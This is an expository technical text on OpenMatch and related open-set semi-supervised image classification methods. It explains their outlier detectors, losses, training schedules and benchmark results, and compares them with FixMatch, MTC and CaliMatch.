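OpenMatch adds an outlier detector to FixMatch. An unlabeled image gets a pseudo-label only if the classifier is confident about its class and the detector also accepts it as a member of that class. Suppose the six-animal classifier gives an image a probability of 0.97 for dog, above the usual threshold of 0.95, but the detector gives dog a probability of only 0.2. FixMatch would train on this image as a dog, while OpenMatch leaves it out. The two probabilities can differ this much because softmax compares dog only with the other five animals, while the detector compares "dog" with "not a dog".

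### The one-vs-all detector

Saito and colleagues use a network with three parts:

- an encoder, which turns an image into features for the other two parts;
- a K-way softmax classifier, as in FixMatch;
- a one-vs-all classifier, which consists of K binary classifiers that each decide whether the image belongs to one particular class.

The dog detector is a binary classifier that outputs a raw score for "dog" and another for "not a dog". A softmax over the two gives q_dog, the probability that the image shows a dog. The six values of q don't have to add up to 1, so a truck can get 0.1 from every detector.

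The softmax classifier first picks a class for an image, and the detector for that class accepts the image if its q is at least 0.5. This is the rule in Saito and colleagues' formula, but they also describe an outlier as an image that all K detectors reject, a rule that would accept more images. Suppose the classifier predicts dog, the dog detector gives 0.2, and the cat detector gives 0.7. The second rule accepts the image because of the cat detector, but the formula rejects it. Rejecting it is safer because the pseudo-label would have been "dog".

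OpenMatch's outlier detector comes from *OVANet* (Saito and Saenko, 2021), a domain adaptation method designed to avoid setting a cutoff by hand. Some earlier methods rejected a fixed share of the images, and others needed labeled outliers to choose a cutoff. *OVANet* instead learns the boundary from the labeled classes. Saito and Saenko reason that if the dog detector learns to exclude cats, its boundary should be tight enough to exclude less similar things as well.

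For a labeled image x of class y, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ova}} = -\ln q_y(x) \;-\; \min_{j\neq y}\, \ln\big(1-q_j(x)\big)$$

The first term trains the detector for the correct class to accept the image. The second trains only one of the other detectors to reject it, whichever gives it the highest probability. For example, if the dog detector gives a labeled dog image 0.8, the cat detector 0.4, the frog detector 0.05 and the rest less than that, the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.73. The update directly changes only the outputs of the dog and cat detectors, not that of the frog detector, which already rejects the image.

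Saito and Saenko explain the hardest-negative rule with an example of three classes, cat, dog and turtle. Turtles look very different from cats, so a cat detector that trains mostly against turtles can put its boundary halfway between the two and accept many unfamiliar animals. Training against dogs forces the boundary closer to the cats. On DomainNet, a large domain-adaptation benchmark, with 200 labeled classes, the detector rejected 74.4% of outliers with the rule and only 11.3% without it. The rule therefore made 0.5 a usable cutoff but did little to improve the ranking of images, since AUROC was 67.6% with it and 66.1% without it.

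The one-vs-all scores did not rank images much better than softmax either. In a comparison without training on unlabeled images, AUROC on DomainNet was 67.3% for the one-vs-all classifier and 65.5% for the top softmax probability. On some other tasks the two were almost equal.

The one-vs-all loss uses no trucks as negative examples, so a dog detector's boundary is not guaranteed to exclude them. The theorem by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks also applies to networks with only two outputs. Far from the training data, a dog detector built this way assigns extremely high confidence to one of its two outputs, which may be "dog".

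### Learning from unlabeled images without pseudo-labels

OpenMatch also trains the detectors on the whole unlabeled pool, using two losses that need no class labels. The first, open-set entropy minimization, comes from *OVANet*. For each unlabeled image u it adds up the entropy of the K detectors:

$$\ell_{\text{em}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[q_j(u)\ln q_j(u) + \big(1-q_j(u)\big)\ln\big(1-q_j(u)\big)\Big]$$

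Entropy is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so this loss makes each detector more certain of its current answer. An output of 0.2 moves towards 0, and one of 0.7 moves towards 1. Minimizing the entropy of a closed-set classifier would push every truck towards some animal class, but these detectors can become more certain that a truck is none of the animals. However, if the horse detector outputs 0.7 for a truck, the loss reinforces the mistake.

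With the pretrained network that Saito and Saenko used, adding entropy minimization raised AUROC from 89.4% to 94.7% on one task from Office, a smaller domain-adaptation benchmark. OpenMatch starts from random weights, so the detectors' early answers are much less reliable. Saito and colleagues therefore add a second loss, soft open-set consistency regularization, which compares the detectors' outputs for two random crops, u₁ and u₂, of the same image:

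$$\ell_{\text{oc}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\big|p_j(t\mid u_1)-p_j(t\mid u_2)\big|^2$$

Here p_j(0) is q_j, the probability that the image belongs to class j, and p_j(1) is 1 − q_j. Suppose the horse detector gives one crop of a truck 0.6 and the other 0.3. The difference is 0.3 for both values of t, so this detector adds 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 to the loss. Training brings the two outputs closer together, perhaps to around 0.45.

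A hard target would round 0.6 up to 1 and train the network to classify the second crop as a horse, and no labeled image of a truck would correct that mistake. The soft loss makes the detector's outputs for the two crops agree without setting either "horse" or "not a horse" as the target.

The consistency loss alone cannot identify outliers, since a detector that gave every image 0.5 would reduce it to zero. The labeled loss rules out such a detector. Saito and colleagues hope that smoother outputs will also make entropy minimization push more images in the right direction, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

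### The order of training

The full loss adds these terms to ordinary cross-entropy and FixMatch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}} + \lambda_{\text{em}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{em}} + \lambda_{\text{oc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}} + \lambda_{\text{fm}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}}$$

Each 𝓛 is an average over a batch, and 𝓛_cls is the softmax classifier's loss on labeled images. The entropy weight is 0.1 and the FixMatch weight is 1. The consistency weight is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Training goes as follows:

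1. For the first ten epochs, of 1,024 steps each, the FixMatch weight is 0. Each step uses 64 labeled images for the two labeled losses and 128 unlabeled images for the entropy and consistency losses.
2. At the end of the tenth epoch, the network checks the whole unlabeled pool and stores the images that the detector accepts.
3. From the eleventh epoch, each step also draws a batch of accepted images and applies FixMatch to them, including its confidence threshold.
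4. After every epoch, the network checks the whole pool again and replaces the stored set, so an image it rejected earlier can return. Training ends after 512 epochs.

An image must therefore pass both tests before it gets a pseudo-label:

| Classifier's prediction | Dog detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, 0.97 | 0.9 | FixMatch trains on it as a dog |
| Dog, 0.97 | 0.2 | The detector rejects it |
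| Dog, 0.80 | 0.9 | The detector accepts it, but it fails the threshold |
| Dog, 0.80 | 0.2 | It fails both tests |

OpenMatch's outlier detector decides once per epoch whether to accept an image, while FixMatch checks confidence each time it draws the image. A truck that the detector wrongly accepts can therefore receive wrong pseudo-labels for up to 1,024 steps before the detector checks it again.

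A second test can raise purity substantially. In the earlier example with a lower threshold, 90% of inliers and 30% of outliers passed, and 97% of the accepted inliers had the right label. Suppose a detector then accepts 95% of the inliers that pass the threshold and 10% of the outliers that pass it. Now 85.5% of all inliers and 3% of all outliers pass both tests. Purity rises from 79% to 95% at π = 0.4, and from 42% to 85% at π = 0.8. These rates are illustrative, and the 10% may be optimistic because the classifier and the detector use the same features, so a truck that the encoder places among the horses is likely to pass both tests.

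Images that the detector rejects still affect the network, because they stay in the entropy and consistency losses throughout training. The two crops also increase the computation OpenMatch needs. *CaliMatch* measured 85.8 billion arithmetic operations per training step on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.3 billion for FixMatch and 42.9 billion for training on labels alone.

### Results on inliers and training outliers

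Saito and colleagues compared OpenMatch mainly with MTC, which sets its cutoff with Otsu's method. The table gives error on inliers and AUROC for training outliers, both in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | Error, MTC | Error, OpenMatch | AUROC, MTC | AUROC, OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 20.3 ± 0.9 | 10.4 ± 0.9 | 96.6 ± 0.6 | 99.3 ± 0.3 |
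| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 100 | 13.7 ± 0.9 | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 98.2 ± 0.3 | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 9.0 ± 0.5 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 33.5 ± 1.2 | 27.7 ± 0.4 | 81.2 ± 3.4 | 87.0 ± 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 100 | 27.9 ± 0.5 | 24.1 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 4.6 | 86.5 ± 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 2.5 | 86.2 ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 33.6 ± 0.3 | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 3.5 | 86.8 ± 1.4 |
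| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 130 | 13.6 ± 0.7 | 10.4 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.8 | 96.4 ± 0.7 |

OpenMatch had the lower error in all eight settings and beat the labels-only model in each by 3 to 25 points. With 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, its error was 10.4%, compared with 20.3% for MTC and 43.2% for FixMatch.

The comparison with FixMatch probably overstates the detector's benefit, because FixMatch alone, with half as many labels, had a lower error in Li and colleagues' setup than OpenMatch's 10.4%. The comparison with MTC is also a little uneven, because Saito and colleagues used settings that MTC's developers had optimized for CIFAR-10. They kept those settings for the other datasets because further tuning didn't help.

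OpenMatch's outlier detector has an AUROC above 99% on CIFAR-10 but only about 87% on CIFAR-100, where a later test suggests that the cutoff may work poorly. *CaliMatch* reports OpenMatch's F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of rejected images that are outliers and the share of outliers that are rejected. F1 was 0.881 on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, and 0.696 on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes and 100 labels per class. Half of the CIFAR-100 test set consists of outliers, so rejecting every image would give an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667, which is only slightly below OpenMatch's score.

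### What soft consistency contributes

Saito and colleagues tested soft consistency by leaving out FixMatch and training models with and without the consistency loss. The table gives the models' AUROC in percent, and the last column repeats the result for the complete method.

| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | Without consistency | With consistency | Complete OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
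| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 60.5 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.9 | 99.3 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 75.8 ± 0.8 | 96.8 ± 0.6 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 70.4 ± 0.1 | 78.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 73.2 ± 0.2 | 85.0 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.4 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 130 | 81.3 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 0.3 | 96.4 ± 0.7 |

The consistency loss raised AUROC by 8 to 21 points, far more than the spread between runs. Models without it did no better than models trained only on labeled data, which scored 63.9% in the first row and 73.9% in the fourth. The models without the consistency loss presumably kept the entropy loss, so entropy minimization alone seems to have done almost nothing for a network trained from scratch. This fits Saito and colleagues' reason for adding the consistency loss.

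Adding FixMatch on the accepted images gave another large gain when labels were few, from 81.3% to 99.3% in the first row, whereas FixMatch on the whole pool had lowered AUROC on the same task. Training on accepted images seems to make the feedback loop helpful, because a better selection of inliers improves the features, and better features improve the next selection.

The consistency loss worked better on the outputs of the detectors than on those of the softmax classifier. When Saito and colleagues applied it to the classifier instead, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% with 50 labels per class and 88.5% with 400. These scores are 8 to 11 points lower than with the loss on the detectors, but higher than with no consistency loss.

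These ablations measure outlier detection, not the error on inliers, so they don't show how much of OpenMatch's accuracy comes from keeping outliers out of FixMatch and how much comes from the better features learned through the two extra losses. A useful test would keep both losses but apply FixMatch to all the unlabeled data.

### New outliers

Saito and colleagues also tested how well OpenMatch detects new outliers, using images from other datasets. They compared it with a fully supervised model trained on labels for every inlier but on no outliers. The table gives AUROC in percent. All models except the supervised one had 100 labels per class on CIFAR-10 and 130 on ImageNet-30.

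| Model | CIFAR-10, training outliers | CIFAR-10, new outliers | ImageNet-30, training outliers | ImageNet-30, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.7 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| MTC | 98.2 | 89.2 | 93.8 | 74.2 |
| OpenMatch | 99.7 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| Fully supervised | 89.4 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 |

On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch beat the fully supervised model at detecting new outliers by 3.4 points on average. Saito and colleagues attribute this to the model's exposure to outliers in the unlabeled pool. The benefit seems to depend on how much the new outliers resemble the old ones. OpenMatch led by 7.9 points on ImageNet images and 5.4 on CIFAR-100, which includes buses and pickup trucks, but trailed by 2.6 on house numbers.

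The advantage did not carry over to ImageNet-30, where the fully supervised model was ahead by 4.2 points on average. It led by 8.3 points on photographs of textures and 7.4 on flowers, but the two were level on dogs. MTC is a clearer example of poor generalization, since it separated training outliers well but did worse than the labels-only model on new ones. A detector with a high AUROC on training outliers may therefore have learned what those outliers look like rather than what makes an image unfamiliar.

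### Outliers that resemble inliers

Saito and colleagues acknowledge that OpenMatch can have difficulty with outliers that look like inliers, and that any outlier detector may have the same problem. Their CIFAR experiments mostly avoid this case because they separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100 so that no broad category, such as flowers, contains both known and unseen classes.

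The bird test in *OVANet* comes closer. Saito and Saenko labeled half of the images of 300 kinds of bird and put the rest in an unlabeled pool with images of 255 other kinds. The one-vs-all detector rejected 63.1% of the outliers, while two methods with preset cutoffs rejected 1.9% and 4.6%. The detector still accepted more than a third of the outliers, even though its network was pretrained on ImageNet and had far more labels than most semi-supervised experiments use.

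Saito and colleagues suggest self-supervised learning, which needs no class labels, as a possible remedy, but their own tests give little support for it. On CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, OpenMatch's error was 10.6% after pretraining with SimCLR, which trains a network to recognize two altered copies of an image as the same, and 10.4% when starting from random weights. Adding SimCLR's loss to a labels-only model slightly lowered AUROC. Training the model to predict how far an image had been rotated helped on CIFAR-10 only when applied to labeled images, and didn't help on CIFAR-100. None of these tests used outliers chosen to resemble the inliers, so they don't rule the suggestion out.

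### Tuning without outliers

Saito and colleagues chose OpenMatch's settings by accuracy on a validation set, a separate group of labeled images with no outliers. This is realistic, since someone with an unchecked pool has no labeled outliers to tune with. It also means that they did not tune the settings behind the published AUROC to the test outliers.

But validation accuracy measures the detector only indirectly. If the detector rejects nearly everything, FixMatch has little to train on, and accuracy should fall towards the labels-only level. If it accepts too many outliers, accuracy falls only if training on them harms the classifier. For example, two settings could both give 90% validation accuracy on animals even if one detector accepts 5% of trucks and the other 40%. The first would be much better for rejecting trucks at test time.

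*CaliMatch* varied OpenMatch's detector cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 and its confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10, with π = 0.6. Accuracy stayed between 85.6% and 86.5% with no clear pattern, so tuning is unlikely to find the best cutoff. This may be because entropy minimization pushes most detector outputs close to 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff affects few images. The results suggest that the default of 0.5 is reasonable, but if the detector confidently accepts an image from an unseen class, such as a truck, moving the cutoff is also unlikely to correct the error.

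*CaliMatch* tries to correct this overconfidence during training. It measures how accurate the classifier and detector are at each confidence level on validation images, then uses those accuracies as softer training targets. Its acceptance rule also changes, adding up the outputs of all K detectors, each weighted by the softmax probability for its class. In the dog example, the score would be 0.97 × 0.2 plus at most 0.03 from the other animals, well below the cutoff of 0.5. On the same CIFAR-10 task, *CaliMatch* roughly halved the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.126 to 0.064. F1 hardly changed, from 0.881 to 0.883, and accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.6%. The validation images are again all inliers, so they can't be used to measure confidence on outliers directly.

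Settings that work for one network may also fail for another. When *CaliMatch* reused its settings with the DenseNet-121 network, OpenMatch's accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 75.2% for training on the labeled data alone. With a ResNet-50, OpenMatch's accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for the labeled data alone.

The validation set also requires labels. Saito and colleagues used 50 validation images per known class on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their experiments with 50 training labels per class needed 100 in total. Someone with only 50 would have to use some of them for validation or accept the default settings. Li and colleagues found that with even fewer labels, the detector itself can reject most of the inliers.

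## When does filtering do more harm than the outliers?

An outlier filter can mistakenly accept an image from an unseen class, such as a truck, which then gets a wrong pseudo-label. It can also mistakenly reject an image from a known class, such as a horse, which would probably have got a correct one. Filtering does more harm than the outliers when the rejected horses would have helped the classifier more than the trucks would have hurt it.

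The harm a filter can do depends on how much the unlabeled pool improves the model. In Su and colleagues' bird experiment with ImageNet weights, training with the contaminated pool gave worse results than training without it, so even a filter that rejected every image would have helped. On CIFAR-10 with very few labels, FixMatch gets most of its accuracy from the pool, so a filter that rejects too much can greatly reduce accuracy.

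### How rejected inliers stay out

OpenMatch applies FixMatch only to images that its one-vs-all detector accepts. With four labels for each of six animals, the dog detector learns from four dogs and 20 other animals. It can separate the dogs from the others in many ways, some of which amount to memorizing the four dogs. An unlabeled dog of another breed in another pose may then get a probability of 0.4 for "dog", just under the cutoff of 0.5.

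OpenMatch's entropy loss still includes that dog, and it pushes an output of 0.4 towards 0, which makes the rejection firmer. The FixMatch loss excludes the dog, so the network is never trained on distorted copies of it with "dog" as the target. OpenMatch checks the whole pool again after each epoch and can readmit the dog if the features improve, but the FixMatch loss has few accepted images with which to improve them. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the network hardly learns from the inliers it has misjudged, so it has little chance to correct the mistake.

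A confidence threshold also excludes inliers, but usually for less time, because thousands of other images pass it and improve the classifier.

A detector that accepts everything does much less damage, because it leaves the underlying method as it was. When *CaliMatch* tested MTC, which sets its cutoff with Otsu's method, MTC's detector treated almost every CIFAR-100 test image as an inlier and had an F1 score of 0.001 for finding outliers. MTC's closed-set accuracy at π = 0.6 was still 63.0%, compared with 60.2% for training on labeled data alone.

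### FixMatch and OpenMatch with few labels

Li and colleagues compared 13 existing methods in one code base, built on USB, a public collection of semi-supervised algorithms. For the open-set methods, they added the released code and first ran it in its original setups, where the results were close to the published ones or better. An error in their version of OpenMatch therefore probably doesn't explain its poor results with fewer labels. Within each task, they ran every method with the same network, data splits and three random seeds. They used the same values for settings that several methods share and took the rest from each method's own paper.

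The table gives closed-set accuracy in percent for FixMatch and OpenMatch. Each score is the average of the best epochs from the three runs.

| Known / unseen classes | FixMatch, 4 labels per class | OpenMatch, 4 labels per class | FixMatch, 25 labels per class | OpenMatch, 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 81.58 ± 6.63 | 43.63 ± 3.26 | 92.94 ± 0.80 | 66.27 ± 1.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 46.27 ± 0.64 | 37.45 ± 2.67 | 66.45 ± 0.74 | 62.70 ± 1.76 |
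| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 48.93 ± 5.05 | 33.74 ± 0.38 | 68.77 ± 0.89 | 66.53 ± 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 43.06 ± 1.21 | 28.54 ± 1.15 | 64.44 ± 0.51 | 61.23 ± 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch trails FixMatch by 38 points with 4 labels per class and by 27 points with 25 labels per class. Scoring each run by its best epoch is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

With 4 labels per class on CIFAR-100, OpenMatch loses about 9 points at π = 0.8 and about 15 at π = 0.5 and 0.2. This pattern is consistent with a detector that rejects images fairly indiscriminately, since more of the rejected images are inliers when π is low. The number of known classes also changes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

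With 25 labels per class, the loss is 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100, far less than on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has more labels in total, between 500 and 2,000 compared with 150 on CIFAR-10. All the detectors share an encoder, so labels for one class can improve the features that the other detectors use.

FixMatch also beat the other five older open-set methods in all eight tasks, but this doesn't show that filtering harmed each of them. MTC is built on MixMatch and beat plain MixMatch in seven of the eight tasks. On CIFAR-10, it led by 6 points with 4 labels per class and by 11 with 25. Unlike FixMatch, MixMatch has no confidence threshold, so it can benefit more from a filter. MTC also sets its cutoff with Otsu's method, which is unlikely to reject nearly everything, as a fixed cutoff of 0.5 can.

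### Three filters on the same pool

Fan and colleagues examined which unlabeled images enter training. On CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, they trained three models that differed only in how they chose these images for the classifier. The first used an OpenMatch-style detector with its normal cutoff. The second used the same detector with a cutoff tuned to keep about as many true inliers as a confidence threshold did. The third used only the classifier's confidence, with τ = 0.95, and did not try to exclude outliers. All figures are percentages from a single data split.

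| Measure | Detector | Detector, tuned cutoff | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 47.20 | 86.53 | 91.65 |
| AUROC | 57.72 | 87.87 | 94.76 |
| Use of unlabeled images | 0.29 | 58.09 | 94.22 |
| Use of outliers | 0.04 | 16.90 | 40.16 |
| Inliers among accepted images | 95.17 | 86.53 | 58.30 |
| Share of inliers accepted | 0.47 | 93.86 | 92.14 |

With its normal cutoff, 95% of the images the detector accepted were inliers, but it accepted only 0.47% of all inliers. If the pool contains 30,000 inliers, that is about 140 images, close to the 150 in the labeled set. If the pool also contained the labeled images without their labels, the detector may have recognized little more than its own training examples.

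Changing the cutoff raised accuracy by 39 points, so this model failed largely because of where the cutoff was set. AUROC also rose by 30 points. Moving a cutoff cannot change the ranking of a fixed set of scores, so the scores must have improved, presumably because the network trained on far more images.

The confidence threshold barely filtered the pool at all. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and 60% of them show animals. Even if every one of the 30,000 inliers passed, the remaining accepted images must be outliers:

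$$r_{\text{out}} \ge \frac{0.9422 \times 50{,}000 - 30{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

At least about 86% of the outliers therefore passed τ = 0.95. Using the table's figure of 92.14% for inliers raises the estimate to 97%, which would mean that vehicles passed slightly more often than animals. Fan and colleagues also used FixMatch's confidence to detect training outliers on the same task, and AUROC was 37.4%, well below chance. The classifier thus tended to be more confident about vehicles than about animals, which makes the higher estimate believable. Chen, Fu and colleagues found that outliers from CIFAR-100 passed only about 2% as often as inliers, so the pass ratio evidently varies widely between experiments.

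The row for outlier use does not, on a simple reading, match the rest of the table. If 40.16% is the share of outliers that entered training, that is about 8,000 images. Adding all 30,000 inliers would bring the total to only 76% of the pool, well short of 94.22%. If 40.16% is a share of the whole pool, the last column is roughly consistent, but the tuned column is not. Subtracting 16.90 from 58.09 leaves 41% of the pool as accepted inliers, or 69% of all inliers, while the table gives 93.86%. The bound of 86% does not depend on this row.

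The tuned column also lists 86.53 as both the accuracy and the percentage of inliers among accepted images. The total and the share of inliers accepted imply that this percentage should be about 97%, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The tuned detector still trailed the confidence threshold by 5 points even though it accepted slightly more inliers, so wrongly rejected inliers can't explain the gap. Fan and colleagues think the outliers helped the classifier. Part of the gap could also be chance, because there was only one data split.

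They also removed the filter from existing methods on CIFAR-100, with 55 known classes and 25 labels per class. OpenMatch's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 71.0%, and MTC's from 60.2% to 60.4%. They changed the network's structure and the detector's training at the same time, so removing the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

### Why OpenMatch succeeded with 50 labels

These results seem to contradict Saito and colleagues, who reported that OpenMatch beat FixMatch by 33 points on CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class. Differences in label count, training setup or tuning could explain the disagreement. Fan and colleagues' experiments help separate these explanations, because they ran OpenMatch's released code with its default settings at both 25 and 50 labels. The table gives closed-set accuracy in percent on the task with six known classes.

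| Experiment | FixMatch, 25 labels per class | OpenMatch, 25 labels per class | FixMatch, 50 labels per class | OpenMatch, 50 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | – | – | 56.8 ± 1.2 | 89.6 ± 0.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 92.94 ± 0.80 | 66.27 ± 1.86 | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues | 91.94 ± 0.16 | 54.88 ± 2.33 | 91.33 ± 0.18 | 91.31 ± 1.18 |

OpenMatch's published score at 50 labels is valid. With the same code and settings, halving the number of labels lowered its score by 36 points, so the label count explains why it succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other. Its AUROC fell from 99.4% to 62.5% for training outliers and from 92.4% to 44.2% for new outliers. Such an abrupt change suggests that the helpful feedback loop between FixMatch and the detector never starts if the early detector accepts too few inliers.

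The training setup explains the other half of the contradiction. FixMatch scored 56.8% in Saito and colleagues' experiment and 91.3% in the later one, with the same number of labels. OpenMatch's 33-point lead disappears against the stronger FixMatch. With 50 labels per class, filtering neither helped nor harmed closed-set accuracy, although OpenMatch was much better at detecting outliers.

Better OpenMatch settings might have prevented much of the collapse at 25 labels. Neither group searched for new settings for such small labeled sets, and tuning the cutoff helped a lot in the three-filter experiment.

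No single label count makes filtering safe. On CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes, Fan and colleagues found that OpenMatch trailed FixMatch by 11.5 points with 25 labels per class but by only 0.2 with 50. On ImageNet-30, OpenMatch still trailed by 11.6 points with 5% of the labels, or about 65 per class. Its AUROC for training outliers was 91.8%, so good outlier ranking can accompany a large loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues found a gap of 4.7 points with the same share of labels. With 1% of the labels, OpenMatch led by 3.8 points, but that is about the spread between runs.

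Filtering helps slightly when labels are more plentiful. *CaliMatch* compared the two methods on four datasets with 50 to 400 labels per class, at π = 0.3 and π = 0.6. OpenMatch was ahead by 0.7 to 1.5 points in seven of the eight settings and behind by 0.1 points in the other. Across these experiments, the gains from filtering were about one point, while the losses sometimes exceeded 30 points.

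### Choosing a cutoff with few labels

Fan and colleagues could tune their cutoff because they knew which unlabeled images were animals. Without that knowledge, one can only try several cutoffs and compare accuracy on a validation set of labeled inliers, and the comparison is unreliable when the set is small.

Oliver and colleagues estimated that measuring accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 validation examples. The figure follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of n independent results misses the true value by ε or more:

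$$P\big(|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. The inequality covers the worst case. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the normal approximation gives about 3,500 images, still far more than are available in this situation. Using all 150 labeled images from the CIFAR-10 task for validation would give a 95% margin of about ±5 points and leave none for training.

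Benchmarks often hide the problem. Oliver and colleagues point out that many papers on SVHN, the house-number dataset, train on 1,000 labels but tune on about 7,000, which a real project would use for training. They add that cross-validation, which rotates the labeled examples between training and validation, takes a lot of computation and may still not be precise enough.

A small validation set can still reveal a collapse. With five held-out labeled images per animal, 30 in total, the standard error is about 9 points at 47% accuracy and 6 points at 87%, so a 40-point difference would normally be obvious. The same images can be used to check the detector. If it accepts only 2 of the 30, it is almost certainly rejecting most of the inliers in the unlabeled pool too, and plain FixMatch is probably the better choice. With four labels per class, holding out one image of each animal provides only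 six images for this check and removes a quarter of the training labels.

Measuring a detector's acceptance rate on the pool requires no labels. A detector that accepts 0.29% of the images is right only if nearly all of the pool is outliers, and the person who collected the images often knows whether that is plausible.

### Calibrating the classifier and the detector

*CaliMatch* keeps OpenMatch's filter but uses softer training targets to correct overconfidence. In detail, it works as follows:

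1. After every epoch, the method groups labeled validation images by the classifier's confidence and measures accuracy in each group.
2. It finds the group that matches the classifier's confidence in each labeled training image. That group's accuracy, γ, becomes the training target for the correct class, and the other classes share the rest equally.
3. It does the same for the detector, with separate groups and accuracies.
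4. It divides the raw scores of the classifier and the detector by two temperatures, which start at 1.5 and change during training.

For a labeled image of class y, the classifier's target for class k is

$$t_k = \begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } k = y\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a labeled dog image a confidence of 0.97, and its predictions on validation images with similar confidence are right 85% of the time. The target becomes 0.85 for dog and 0.03 for each of the other five animals. Training towards this target lowers the network's confidence. γ rises with validation accuracy, so nobody has to set the amount of smoothing by hand.

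The table gives closed-set accuracy in percent at π = 0.6, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Labels only | FixMatch | OpenMatch | CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50 | 85.82 ± 1.24 | 94.20 ± 0.32 | 95.67 ± 0.14 | 96.56 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 76.96 ± 0.39 | 85.52 ± 0.54 | 86.19 ± 0.74 | 87.62 ± 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 60.24 ± 0.53 | 64.66 ± 0.53 | 65.65 ± 1.02 | 68.56 ± 1.08 |
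| TinyImageNet | 100 | 39.68 ± 0.68 | 42.90 ± 0.54 | 44.02 ± 0.63 | 44.66 ± 0.37 |

CaliMatch beat OpenMatch by 0.6 to 2.9 points and FixMatch by 1.8 to 3.9. On the full ImageNet collection, with 500 known classes and 150 labels per class, CaliMatch reached 63.0%, OpenMatch 61.8%, and training on labeled data alone 56.7%. The gains were larger with networks whose settings had not been tuned. With a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, where OpenMatch did worse than training on labeled data alone, CaliMatch scored 80.8% and OpenMatch 71.6%.

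Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from calibrating the classifier. This alone raised OpenMatch's accuracy from 86.2% to 87.6%, while calibrating only the detector raised it to 86.5%. Yet the model with only a calibrated detector was the best at finding outliers, with an F1 of 0.909, and the model with only a calibrated classifier was the worst, at 0.858. With 400 labels per class, better outlier detection evidently contributes little to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, calibrating both raised accuracy by 2.9 points, more than the sum of the gains from calibrating the classifier alone (1.3) and the detector alone (0.5).

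The adjustment has to depend on the network's actual accuracy. When *CaliMatch* applied ordinary label smoothing, which softens every target by the same amount, to OpenMatch's classifier and outlier detector, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.5% and the detector's training became unstable.

Calibration addresses wrongly rejected inliers less directly. Dividing a binary detector's two raw scores by the same temperature never changes which is larger. If the dog detector gives an unlabeled dog a probability of 0.1, a higher temperature might raise it to 0.3, but never past 0.5. The softer targets may help the network learn better features, and the dog may then pass, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

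The method also needs validation labels to measure accuracy at each level of confidence. *CaliMatch* set aside 10% of the training data for this. If that means 10% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, the validation set includes about 3,000 labeled animal images, more than the 2,400 used to train the model. With only 24 labels in total, most of the confidence groups would contain one image or none.

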